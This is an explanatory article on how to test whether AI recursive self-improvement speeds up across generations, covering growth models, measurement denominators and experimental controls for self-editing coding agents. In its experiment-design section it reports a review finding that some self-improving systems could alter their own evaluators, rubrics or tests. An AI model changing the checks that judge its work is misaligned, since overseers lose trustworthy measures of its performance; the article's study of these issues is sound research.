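# How to test whether recursive self-improvement accelerates across generations, and when to accept or reject the claim

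## What it means for self-improvement to accelerate

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build its successor, which then helps build the next one. Programs that edit their own code do this on a small scale, and AI companies do it on a large scale when their engineers use the current model to write software and run experiments for its successor. Each round of improvement might come faster than the last, at the same rate, or more slowly, and these patterns can be hard to tell apart in the first few rounds.

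Acceleration matters mainly because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a safety team needs two years to prepare for some level of capability. The team can estimate when to begin by extending the current trend if AI systems improve at a steady rate, but that estimate will be too late if the rate is rising. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that a future in which the trend stalls would give societies the most time to adapt, while the faster futures would leave "far less room for preparation". Some of that preparation has barely started. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which AI company staff warned that the world has no technical or governance tools for deliberately pacing progress at the frontier.

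### Good's argument and the step it skips

The classic argument for a rising rate comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

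It follows almost from the definition that the machine could design a better one, but not how large the improvement would be or how long it would take, so the definition alone doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". The successor might need ten times as long to find an improvement half as large. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named one premise that would help, the proportionality thesis, which Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. But even a machine with twice the design ability will slow down if the next improvement is three times as hard to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that the explosion may not come if ideas become harder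 to find, or if the loop runs short of something it needs, such as computing power, data or human labour.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Most of the vocabulary can be explained using a coding agent, a program that fixes bugs in software with little human help. The agent uses a language model to generate text and code. The model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. The scaffold is an ordinary program that builds the prompts, connects the model to tools, stores notes and controls when the agent tries again.

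Now someone gives the agent its own scaffold to work on. The agent's logs show that many attempts fail because the model never receives the results of earlier tests, so the agent rewrites the scaffold to include those results in the next prompt. The new version fixes more bugs than the old one on a set of trial problems, so it replaces the old one and makes the next edit to the scaffold.

That replacement completes one generation. An unbroken series of generations from one starting agent is a lineage. A second run from the same starting agent is a second lineage, and it may turn out quite differently because a language model's output is partly random. The improver is the system that makes the changes. In the example, the improver and the system it changes are the same program, but designers can also separate them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers both arrangements.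 The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that modifies itself, tests each modification and keeps an archive of varied versions to branch from. In Hyperagents, an editable "meta-agent" is used to improve a separate agent that does the tasks. In an AI company, the improver consists of the researchers, the current model and the tools they share.

The weights in the example never change, so all of the lineage's gains come from a better program around the same model. A company's next model, by contrast, usually has new weights from a new training run. Sunehag (2026) notes in *From Grind to Grasp* that people who say a model knows something sometimes mean the weights alone and sometimes the whole workflow, and that whether it does can depend on which they mean. Anyone comparing generations therefore has to include the same parts of the system each time.

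### Four claims

A report that an AI system is improving itself could mean any of the following:

1. The system got better.
2. The system got better at improving systems.
3. The rate of improvement is rising.
4. The rate would go on rising with outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, held constant.

A higher bug-fixing score shows only that the system got better. The rewritten scaffold (the system's orchestration code) may handle bug reports well without helping at all with rewriting scaffolds. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) applies this distinction to a real system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which revises its own scaffold. Whether those revisions count as recursive development depends on how they affect later updates.

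*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) turns the distinction into two questions: does the system act better, and does the new procedure teach better? The second calls for a comparison from a common start. Let P be a procedure for improving a learner, L₀ the starting learner, and J the score of whatever comes out. A new procedure P′ is better than P if

J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀))

with the same resources and the same evaluation on both sides. The common start matters because otherwise the later improver would also have a later system to work on, perhaps one with most of the easy faults already gone, and its results would mix its own skill with the state of its material.

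Sunehag calls a positive result "recursive gain", meaning that the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag reserves "recursive self-improvement" for cases where such gains continue along a sequence of systems, so one unusually good successor would not qualify.

Anthropic runs something close to a common-start comparison. Its staff give each new model the same kind of task, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. This is good evidence that the later model is a better improver on one narrow task. But the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as the essay cautions,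 and it doesn't measure how fast Claude models are improving.

Self-improvement accelerates only if the gains from one version to the next grow. Suppose an agent's scores over five versions are 40, 50, 58, 64 and 68. Every version beats its parent, but the gains are 10, 8, 6 and 4, so the rate of improvement is falling.

It would be a mistake to conclude from those shrinking gains that the agent had stopped becoming a better improver. Imagine that each generation is 20% stronger as an improver than the one before, that each further improvement is 30% harder to find, and that the gain is simply strength divided by difficulty. Starting from a score of 40:

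| Step | Gain this improver would make on the original agent | Difficulty of the improvement now needed | Actual gain | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent builds generation 1 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Generation 1 builds generation 2 | 12.0 | 1.30 | 9.2 | 59.2 |
| Generation 2 builds generation 3 | 14.4 | 1.69 | 8.5 | 67.8 |
| Generation 3 builds generation 4 | 17.3 | 2.20 | 7.9 | 75.6 |

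A common-start comparison would show real recursive gain at every step, even though the lineage would be slowing down. If the two percentages were swapped, the lineage would speed up.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same contest at the level of a whole research organisation and calls the rising difficulty "frontier hardening". The model adds two other factors that slow progress. Only part of the potential benefit survives the development pipeline, and that part arrives only after the successor has passed its checks and gone into use. Until then, a company can have a much better improver and see no change in its pace. Anthropic has already experienced one such slowdown, when human code review became a bottleneck as its engineers and models produced more code.

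Conversely, a lineage whose improver never gets better can show rising gains if someone doubles its computing budget every round. Sunehag cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort rose across many industries while its productivity declined, so progress depended on ever more input. The claim that progress accelerates with constant inputs therefore needs to be stated separately. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs (the exact condition comes from growth models). A researcher can fix the budget in a laboratory experiment, but an AI company's budget seldom stays constant.

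### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" does not specify which of the four claims is meant. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of its researchers identified three current uses. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the phrase for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others use it only for fully autonomous improvement, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The researchers decided to stop using it as a technical term.

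The any-feedback sense is common in the press and in interviews. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied "recursive self-improvement" to AI that helps speed up AI research. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement for his company's faster model development but said human oversight would remain essential. This sense is easy to meet. A good lathe meets it by helping to make the next lathe, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost anything since the dawn of humanity could be described as a technology contributing to its own improvement.

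Favaro and Clark set a much higher bar: an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They add that "we are not there yet". In *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. He thinks the prosaic version has begun at Anthropic and gives the maximalist version a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, since an automated process can still run into diminishing returns, nor is it required, since research done by people can also speed up.

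In the strongest sense, self-improvement accelerates when growth is faster than exponential. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80. In faster-than-exponential growth the factor itself rises, as in 10, 20, 60, 240. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think that recursive improvement could in principle produce such growth, though they expect that in finite systems frictions would eventually slow it into an S-curve. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert lists three requirements: the loop is closed, each new model yields bigger improvements than the last, and the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. He doubts that they will hold, and forecasts "lossy" self-improvement, in which models become central to their own development but progress still looks closer to linear than exponential. Lambert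 and Kavukcuoglu could agree on every measurement of the same laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement was happening there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", used it in an older sense. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his meaning as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as well as its performance on tasks. This definition requires the system to get better at improving itself, but it implies nothing definite about the rate of improvement.

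A researcher who sets out to test "recursive self-improvement" has not yet said what result would count against it. A testable version would be that, in lineages that start from a particular agent and have the same computing budget every round, the gain per generation rises over ten generations, measured on tasks that were not used to choose which successors to keep.

### Per generation, per month, per unit of resources

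A rate also needs a denominator, and the choice can reverse the answer. Here is an invented lineage in which every generation brings the same gain but arrives sooner and uses more computation, counted in hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models:

| Generation | Gain in points | Months taken | GPU-hours used | Gain per month | Gain per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
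| 1 | 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 4,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The rate of improvement is constant when measured per generation, triples when measured per month, and falls by three quarters when measured per unit of computation. All three describe the same history correctly, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Someone preparing for more capable systems should use the monthly rate, because the time they have to prepare is calendar time. To judge whether the agents are becoming more efficient improvers, a reader should use the rate per unit of computation, because the shorter intervals here might come entirely from the extra computation.

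The term "resources" is itself too vague. Sunehag observes that as companies delegate coding and research to agents, each improvement can take more computation but less human effort. If the three generations above had taken 600, 300 and 100 hours of human work, the gain per human hour would have risen sixfold while the gain per GPU-hour dropped. Where human time is the scarce input, that shift alone can speed up progress in calendar time.

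Companies often base their statements about acceleration on the time between generations. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that in September 2026 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind pointed to recent versions of the Gemini model, developed only weeks apart, as a sign that improvement may be getting faster. Short intervals are consistent with acceleration per month, but establishing it also requires measuring how much each version gained. If a company switched from releasing a 10-point improvement every two months to releasing a 5-point improvement every month, its generations would arrive twice as often, but it would still gain 5 points per month.

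## What growth models say should be observed

Economists have long modelled whether a field speeds up or slows down as it advances, and several authors have adapted those models to AI. Each model replaces "self-improvement accelerates" with a claim about measurable quantities, so data could contradict it.

### Elasticity and the three regimes

Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which researchers raise the level of a technology each year. The size of each year's improvement depends on the number of researchers and the level already reached. For AI, the level is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a better training method reaches the same capability with half the computation.

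The level already reached can help or hinder further progress. Earlier discoveries serve as tools for later ones, but they also leave fewer easy ideas to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that AI researchers have already taken some of their easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Economists say research has diminishing returns when each further improvement takes more effort than the last.

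The elasticity of yearly improvements to the existing level of technology shows which effect is stronger. It is the percentage change in yearly improvements when the level rises by 1% and the number of researchers stays constant. If the elasticity is one, improvements keep pace with the level, and the technology grows exponentially, at a steady percentage rate. If it is below one, improvements fall behind the level and the growth rate declines. If it is above one, the growth rate rises without any new outside input.

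If the elasticity E stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to the level raised to the power E − 1. An eightfold rise in the level then has these effects, compared with the start:

| Elasticity | Growth rate | Time to add a further 10% | Absolute gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.66 times | 1.52 times | 5.3 times |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 1.52 times | 0.66 times | 12.1 times |

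The last column can mislead because, even at an elasticity of 0.8, the absolute gain per year is five times what it was. A plot on a linear axis therefore curves upward even though the growth rate has dropped by a third. Researchers testing for acceleration have to specify whether their hypothesis concerns the growth rate or the absolute gain.

In growth models, self-sustaining acceleration requires the growth rate to rise with the level of technology when staff and equipment are held constant. A flat or falling rate would count against it. Most technologies fail this test. Cunningham and colleagues report elasticities well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the condition fails if the only feedback is from old ideas to new ones.

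### When AI does part of the research

AI adds a second loop. Higher algorithmic efficiency produces more capable models, and those models help find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues add the two loops together, so acceleration sustains itself when

(elasticity of improvements to the level) + (elasticity of improvements to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to the level) > 1

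The last two terms multiply because a higher level makes models more capable, and more capable models raise yearly improvements. Suppose a 1% rise in the level would by itself raise yearly improvements by 0.5%. It also makes models 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises yearly improvements by another 0.5%. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that each 1% of capability raises yearly improvements by 0.75%, the total rises to 1.1, which is above 1, and growth speeds up even though ideas are just as hard to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues similarly that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

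To apply the condition to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three factors that must exceed one:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation.
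- **The response of research effort to capability** is the unknown. It must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

To meet the condition, one more index point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so on this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

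In a survey published in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is an estimated 9% per point, which gives the AI loop a little over half the strength it needs.

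Both figures are very rough. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes engineering work, which is only part of research, and it comes from a survey about one model, while the 16 points are for another. The threshold is also uncertain, because the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole development process. Using tenfold instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, while using 1.5-fold would raise it to about 42%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

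The 9% gain in research productivity per index point is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. The gain could have been 3% for the early points and 15% for the latest ones. Cunningham and colleagues believe that it is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Tracking the gain per point from one model to the next would directly test whether it is rising.

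Tadepalli's calibration, from October 2026, is almost exactly at the boundary. It separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of research effort combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given stock of chips produces on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. Improving capability alone is not enough either, because it spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding automated researchers. Each kind of progress must therefore at least double for every doubling of cumulative research effort.

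At the central estimates, efficiency grows 2.1-fold with each doubling, barely above the twofold minimum. Tadepalli expresses this as a return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The return on capability is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceeded one in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The model leaves out the computation needed for experiments, which could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

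The two calibrations differ less than they appear to, since both put the return to research near one. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI contributes too little at present. Tadepalli projects where the process leads if AI keeps taking over more research tasks at its recent pace. Both could be right, in which case the AI loop is too weak today but might become just strong enough later. A measurement of the rate of efficiency progress would be most useful, because that rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, more than any other input.

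### A reproduction number for improvements

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, treats an improvement rather like an infection. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's reproduction number, R, compares the help that an improvement gives to later research with the difficulty it adds:

R = (feedback strength × share that survives the development pipeline) ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

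Suppose a 1% gain in capability could raise later research productivity by 3%, but only half of that benefit survives a company's review, testing and deployment, leaving 1.5%. If the same gain makes the next improvement 2% harder to find, R is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the effect of each improvement fades over successive development cycles. If the company then reorganises its review process so that 80% of the benefit survives, R rises above the threshold of 1 to 1.2, and the effect compounds even though the model is no more capable than before.

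Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, as the falling cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. An R above one is therefore the same condition as an elasticity above one if feedback arrives without delay. The model adds delayed feedback and a clear account of why speed is poor evidence.

Fast progress does not show that R exceeds one. In the model's basic form, a company that doubles its research output reaches each new improvement twice as soon but also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so R stays the same. Feedback can also speed up AI research considerably while R remains below one, meaning that the process does not amplify itself. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R never reaches one, yet feedback cuts the time to an advanced level of capability from 96 years to 74. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of the quantities behind them.

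R can also exceed one with little to show for it. Imagine that a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of its expected path. Without feedback, the head start would fade, because the company would meet harder problems sooner. Let d be the yearly rate of that fading, which Burtsev calls damping, and τ the delay in years before an improvement comes back as better research. When R is close to one, the head start grows each year at a rate of about

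d(R − 1) ÷ (1 + dRτ)

With R = 1.2, damping of 0.5 a year and a delay of half a year, the head start's growth rate is 0.1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.077 a year. At about 8% a year, the head start takes nine years to double. With R = 0.8, it would shrink by about 8% a year. A company that began 1% ahead would be 1.08% ahead a year later if R were 1.2, and 0.92% ahead if R were 0.8. That difference would be very hard to see in benchmark scores.

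The pace of progress changes just as slowly. A company that gained 10 points this year on a logarithmic capability scale would gain about 10.8 next year. More staff and computation would make the amplification more visible, but with an R of 1.2, a head start can grow by at most 20% in each half-year cycle, or 44% a year, however much the company spends.

Burtsev concludes that researchers should estimate the feedback and the rising difficulty separately, over several development cycles, instead of relying on the slope of a benchmark curve. Researchers can estimate the feedback directly in controlled experiments on small agents. It is much harder to isolate in companies, partly because bottlenecks determine how much of each gain remains.

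A test can also miss self-amplification if it covers one company instead of the whole industry. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to further improvement 0.8 times as large there and 0.3 times as large at a rival that copies its methods, and the same holds in reverse. Each company's own reproduction number is 0.8, below the threshold of 1, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Even a careful study of either company alone would find no self-amplification.

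### Less work for the next improvement

Sunehag's criterion, which builds on recursive gain, measures work rather than the growth curve. It requires a successor to need less work than its predecessor for a comparable further improvement, or to achieve a larger improvement on the same budget.

Sunehag's criterion measures each system from its own starting level, so a successor that is better at finding improvements can still fail if they have become harder to find. This makes the criterion stricter than a comparison from a common start. In the earlier lineage, improvers grew 20% stronger each generation while improvements became 30% harder to find. That lineage passes a common-start comparison at every step but fails Sunehag's criterion, because each generation needs about 8% more work than its predecessor to make a comparable improvement.

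The predecessor must also have contributed to its successor, meaning that changing some part of the predecessor would change how the successor is built. This rules out a successor that engineers built entirely without the predecessor. The evaluation and the rules for counting work must also stay the same across all generations.

Those rules can change the result, because Sunehag counts human and machine work separately. Suppose an improvement takes 400 hours of human work, at 100 hours a week, and 3,000 GPU-hours, at 1,000 a week. If the two can run in parallel, the improvement takes four weeks. At the same rates, the successor's next improvement takes 200 human hours and 3,500 GPU-hours, and finishes in three and a half weeks. The result is positive for human work, which halved, and negative for machine work, which rose by a sixth, so anyone testing the criterion should say beforehand which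 one counts.

"Comparable" also needs a definition. At an elasticity of 0.8, an eightfold rise in the level makes the next 10% gain take about 50% longer, while a gain of a fixed absolute size takes a fifth as long. The lineage therefore passes only if comparable improvements are defined as equal amounts rather than equal percentages.

### What each account would count as success

If AI is contributing to the research, outside inputs are constant, feedback is immediate and comparable improvements are equal percentage gains, then an elasticity above one, a reproduction number above one and falling work per improvement all describe the same process. All three accounts also imply rejecting the claim for a company that speeds up only because it doubles its computing budget every year.

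They differ over the role of AI. The elasticity condition can hold even if AI does none of the research, as long as old ideas make new ones much easier for people to find. Sunehag would not count this as recursive self-improvement, since no system helped build its successor. Burtsev's ratio does not cover this case, because it assumes progress gets harder as the field advances.

These criteria also require different evidence. An economist could support the elasticity condition with a record of growth rates at different levels, adjusted for changes in staff and computation, or with estimates of the separate factors. When human hours fall and GPU-hours rise, the two must also be combined into one measure of effort, which Cunningham and colleagues do by weighting each input by its share of spending. Calculating Burtsev's R requires estimates of feedback strength, survival through the pipeline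 and rising difficulty, and R can exceed one before anyone notices faster progress. Sunehag's criterion requires a matched trial of each system against its successor, and one successful trial is not enough to meet it.

Sunehag's test seems best suited to the laboratory, where researchers can save every generation and run it again. The elasticity approach is more practical for companies because outsiders can estimate its inputs, although the 9% figure shows how weak those estimates still are.

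### Acceleration that comes to an end

None of the three accounts implies that acceleration will last. An elasticity describes the response at a particular level of technology, and it can fall as the technology advances. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 units, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total cost from 100 to 75, and a tenfold improvement cuts it to 55. Even if the process cost nothing, the total would still be 50. Progress could speed up for a while as AI improved that process, then stall until someone improved the other. Some methods also have a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

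Burtsev's model produces the same pattern when research approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. Progress keeps getting harder near the limit, so R eventually falls below one. In a scenario with weak amplification, R starts at 0.75 and rises at first because a larger share of each gain passes through the pipeline. It exceeds one about a tenth of the way to the limit and falls back below one before the system is a third of the way there. There is no obvious takeoff, but the system gets halfway to the limit in about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit outward and start another period of amplification.

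Shortening the time between generations can also create a temporary acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) considers a process in which every generation brings the same percentage gain but arrives sooner than the one before. Suppose the gain is 10% and the time per generation falls from twelve months to six, then three, then one. Yearly growth rises from 10% to 21%, 46% and 214%. If no generation can take less than a month, growth then stays at 214% a year. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely, because some steps always take time. He describes a possible sequence in which AI progress moves from its present exponential growth through a period of acceleration to a much faster exponential, then levels off at a ceiling.

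Under Sunehag's criterion, the work needed for an improvement of a fixed size can fall only a finite number of times. If the improvement takes 100 steps at first, that number can be reduced at most 99 times, since every success takes at least one step. After that, further recursive gain has to come from larger improvements on the same budget.

So a lineage can accelerate for five generations and then slow down without contradicting any of these accounts. A testable hypothesis needs to state the range it covers, such as the first ten generations or a particular span of capability. Tadepalli's definition of a software intelligence explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising however far the technology advances, which no finite set of observations could establish. A short run of rising rates establishes still less about the most extreme forecasts, in which capability grows towards infinity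 by a fixed date. In Ord's example, monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continued, capability would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite on every future date.

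## Designing an experiment in which each generation builds the next

The growth models compare rates of progress under constant outside inputs, and researchers can hold those inputs constant in a laboratory experiment. They can also restart the whole lineage from the same point.

The simplest experiment runs one lineage on a fixed budget and scores each generation. It can show whether gains are growing, but not whether recursion contributes to the growth. To test that, the team needs a second run in which the improver never changes, and a separate trial in which early and late improvers each work on the same system.

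### What each generation inherits

Before the first run of a coding agent that edits its own scaffold, its designers have to decide which parts a successor inherits and which parts nobody may change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful design. The meta agent that improves the task agent can also rewrite itself, because both belong to one program. Successors inherit the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the code that decides how often to call the language model. The language model stays fixed, as do the evaluator, the task data, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agents to build on.

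Each part of the experiment that stays fixed removes another explanation for a rising curve. If the supplier of the language model upgrades it halfway through, every later generation benefits, so the team should stay with one version. An agent with internet access could copy an improvement that somebody else published. A changing evaluator is worse, because scores from before and after the change no longer share a scale. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them, the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those reported no fixed outside reference.

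Human help is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics experiment in which people repaired the surrounding software about twice for every skill change the system accepted. When a team can't avoid such repairs, it can log the hours spent on them and make the same repair in every run.

An agent that keeps notes on its failed edits may improve faster because the notes have grown, even though its code hasn't changed. Whether the notes count as part of the improver determines what the team must freeze in the control run, so the team has to decide this. A lineage that inherits weights or training data can improve beyond what better prompts can achieve, but every generation then needs a training run.

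A successor can inherit all of this while another system keeps making the edits. That is a reasonable way to make a better agent, but to test recursion, the successor has to make the next edit. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent and builds on the best version so far. In the main run, a separate production agent wrote all 99 proposed rewrites. The research agents got better at their tasks, but none of them built its own successor, so the run resembles a frozen-improver control more than a recursive lineage. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses one fixed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to revise both the scaffold and the weights of another.

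It is also better to fix any problems with the starting agent's output format before the first generation. The first agent in *Hyperagents* scored zero at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper because its answers were in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues point out that part of the early improvement therefore came from learning the required format. In a test for acceleration, one such repair could produce a very large first gain and make everything after it look like a slowdown.

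### Giving every round the same budget

It helps to divide the work into rounds in which the improver uses a fixed budget and proposes its best candidate. A round completes a generation if the candidate replaces its predecessor. Otherwise, the round's gain is zero.

The budget can cap tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), computation or wall-clock time. An equal number of proposals is a poor substitute. Suppose an improver that never gets better gains 0.4 points for every million tokens it spends, and the team allows 100 proposals a round. The first round uses 10 million tokens and gains 4 points. Then a successor adds a retry loop that doubles the tokens used for each proposal, and the next successor doubles them again:

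| Round | Proposals | Tokens used | Gain in points | Gain per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 million | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 million | 8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 million | 16 | 0.4 |

The gains double every round, but all of the apparent acceleration comes from the larger budget. Chen and colleagues recommend stating which quantity the experimenters matched, because the same number of proposals can use different amounts of tokens, training computation or time. Only 37% of the 90 studies compared their system with a baseline on the same budget.

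The budget's unit also determines which improvements the experiment can detect. AIDE² gives each agent a fixed dollar budget per task to cover its tokens and the running of its solutions. The last agent it accepted used much shorter prompts than the original, so it could run more search steps for the same money. Under a cap on steps, shorter prompts would not have allowed any extra search. However, if a supplier cut its prices, a dollar cap would allow more search even if the agent hadn't improved. The team can prevent this by calculating costs from a price list fixed at the start.

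One sensible design caps tokens and GPU-hours separately and logs wall-clock time. The caps should cover failed proposals and testing, because testing a candidate can use more resources than writing it, as it did in AIDE². If the claim concerns human effort, every generation needs the same cap on machine work. Sunehag's definition of least human work includes this condition. Without it, a team could save researchers' hours by buying more computation.

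### The frozen-improver control

In the pseudocode for *Hyperagents*, the control differs from the main experiment by one line. Normally the chosen agent modifies itself. In the control, the original agent modifies the chosen agent. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Save a complete copy of the original agent, including its prompts, tools and notes.
2. Run the recursive lineage. In each round, the latest accepted agent edits its own code.
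3. Run the control from the same starting agent. In each round, the saved original edits the latest agent that the control run has accepted. It has the same budget, selection rule and kind of test results.
4. Score the agents from both runs on the same held-out tasks.
5. Repeat the pair several times with new random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices.

Without this control, a rising curve may only reflect a longer search. Suppose every proposal has a 5% chance of finding an edit that adds 2 points. An improver that never changes will gain about 2 points in 20 proposals and about 10 points in 100. Its curve can even bend upward if an early edit makes the agent's error logs readable, because later faults then become easier for any improver to find, including the original one.

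A test of acceleration should compare how quickly gains grow in each run. Suppose the recursive lineage gains 5, 6, 7 and 8 points in successive generations. If the frozen improver gains 5 points every time, letting the improver change is the likely cause of the growth. If the frozen improver also gains 5, 6, 7 and 8, the lineage has still accelerated, but recursion has contributed nothing.

A weak original improver is easy to outperform. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple meta agent, so they also ran an older system whose instructions people had customised for each field. This second control helps show whether the learned improver can match one that engineers would have written anyway.

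The frozen agent could still read the growing archive of earlier agents and their scores, just as the agent in the main run could, so comparing the two runs isolates the effect of changes to the improver's code. A team that also wants to measure the archive's value needs another run without it.

### The same-start comparison

After a couple of rounds, the recursive and frozen runs are working on different agents. One agent may still have obvious faults to fix when the other has no obvious faults left. The control therefore measures the value of letting the improver change over a whole run, but it does not directly compare an early improver with a late one.

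The team can run the common-start comparison that defined recursive gain on improvers saved from several generations. Zhang and colleagues call their measure of the result improvement@k. An improver makes up to k new versions of a task agent (k = 50 in their experiments). The measure is the test score of the version that does best on a validation set, minus the starting agent's test score. The improver stays fixed during the trial, so the measure reflects its skill at improving other agents and not its skill at improving itself.

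The next table shows why a lineage curve can't replace this trial. It gives the gains, in points, that three improvers from an invented lineage would make in one round on each of three agents:

| Improver | Working on the original agent | Working on generation 1 | Working on generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **12** | 7 | 3 |
| Generation 1 | 14 | **9** | 5 |
| Generation 2 | 16 | 11 | **7** |

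The lineage produces only the gains in bold, which shrink from 12 to 7 points. Yet in every column each improver gains 2 points more than the one before it, so this is another lineage that slows down despite real recursive gain. A lineage can also speed up without its improver getting better. This would happen if all three improvers gained 4 points on the original agent, 6 on generation 1 and 9 on generation 2.

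Chen and colleagues prove that more lineages of the same kind cannot settle the question if each version of the system always comes with the same improver. The experiment has to pair a version with an improver that the lineage would not have given it. The frozen-improver control can supply one such pair with little extra work. If both runs continue from the same saved copy of generation 1, their second round compares the original improver with generation 1's improver on an identical agent. In the table, the results are 7 for the original improver and 9 for generation 1's.

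The starting systems must be identical, since two agents with equal scores may have very different room for improvement. They should also be unfamiliar to the improvers. An improver from generation 5 that receives the original agent could copy in parts of its own code and win easily without showing any skill at finding new improvements. Chen and colleagues did not count one experiment as a same-start comparison because the later improver brought parts of solutions with it.

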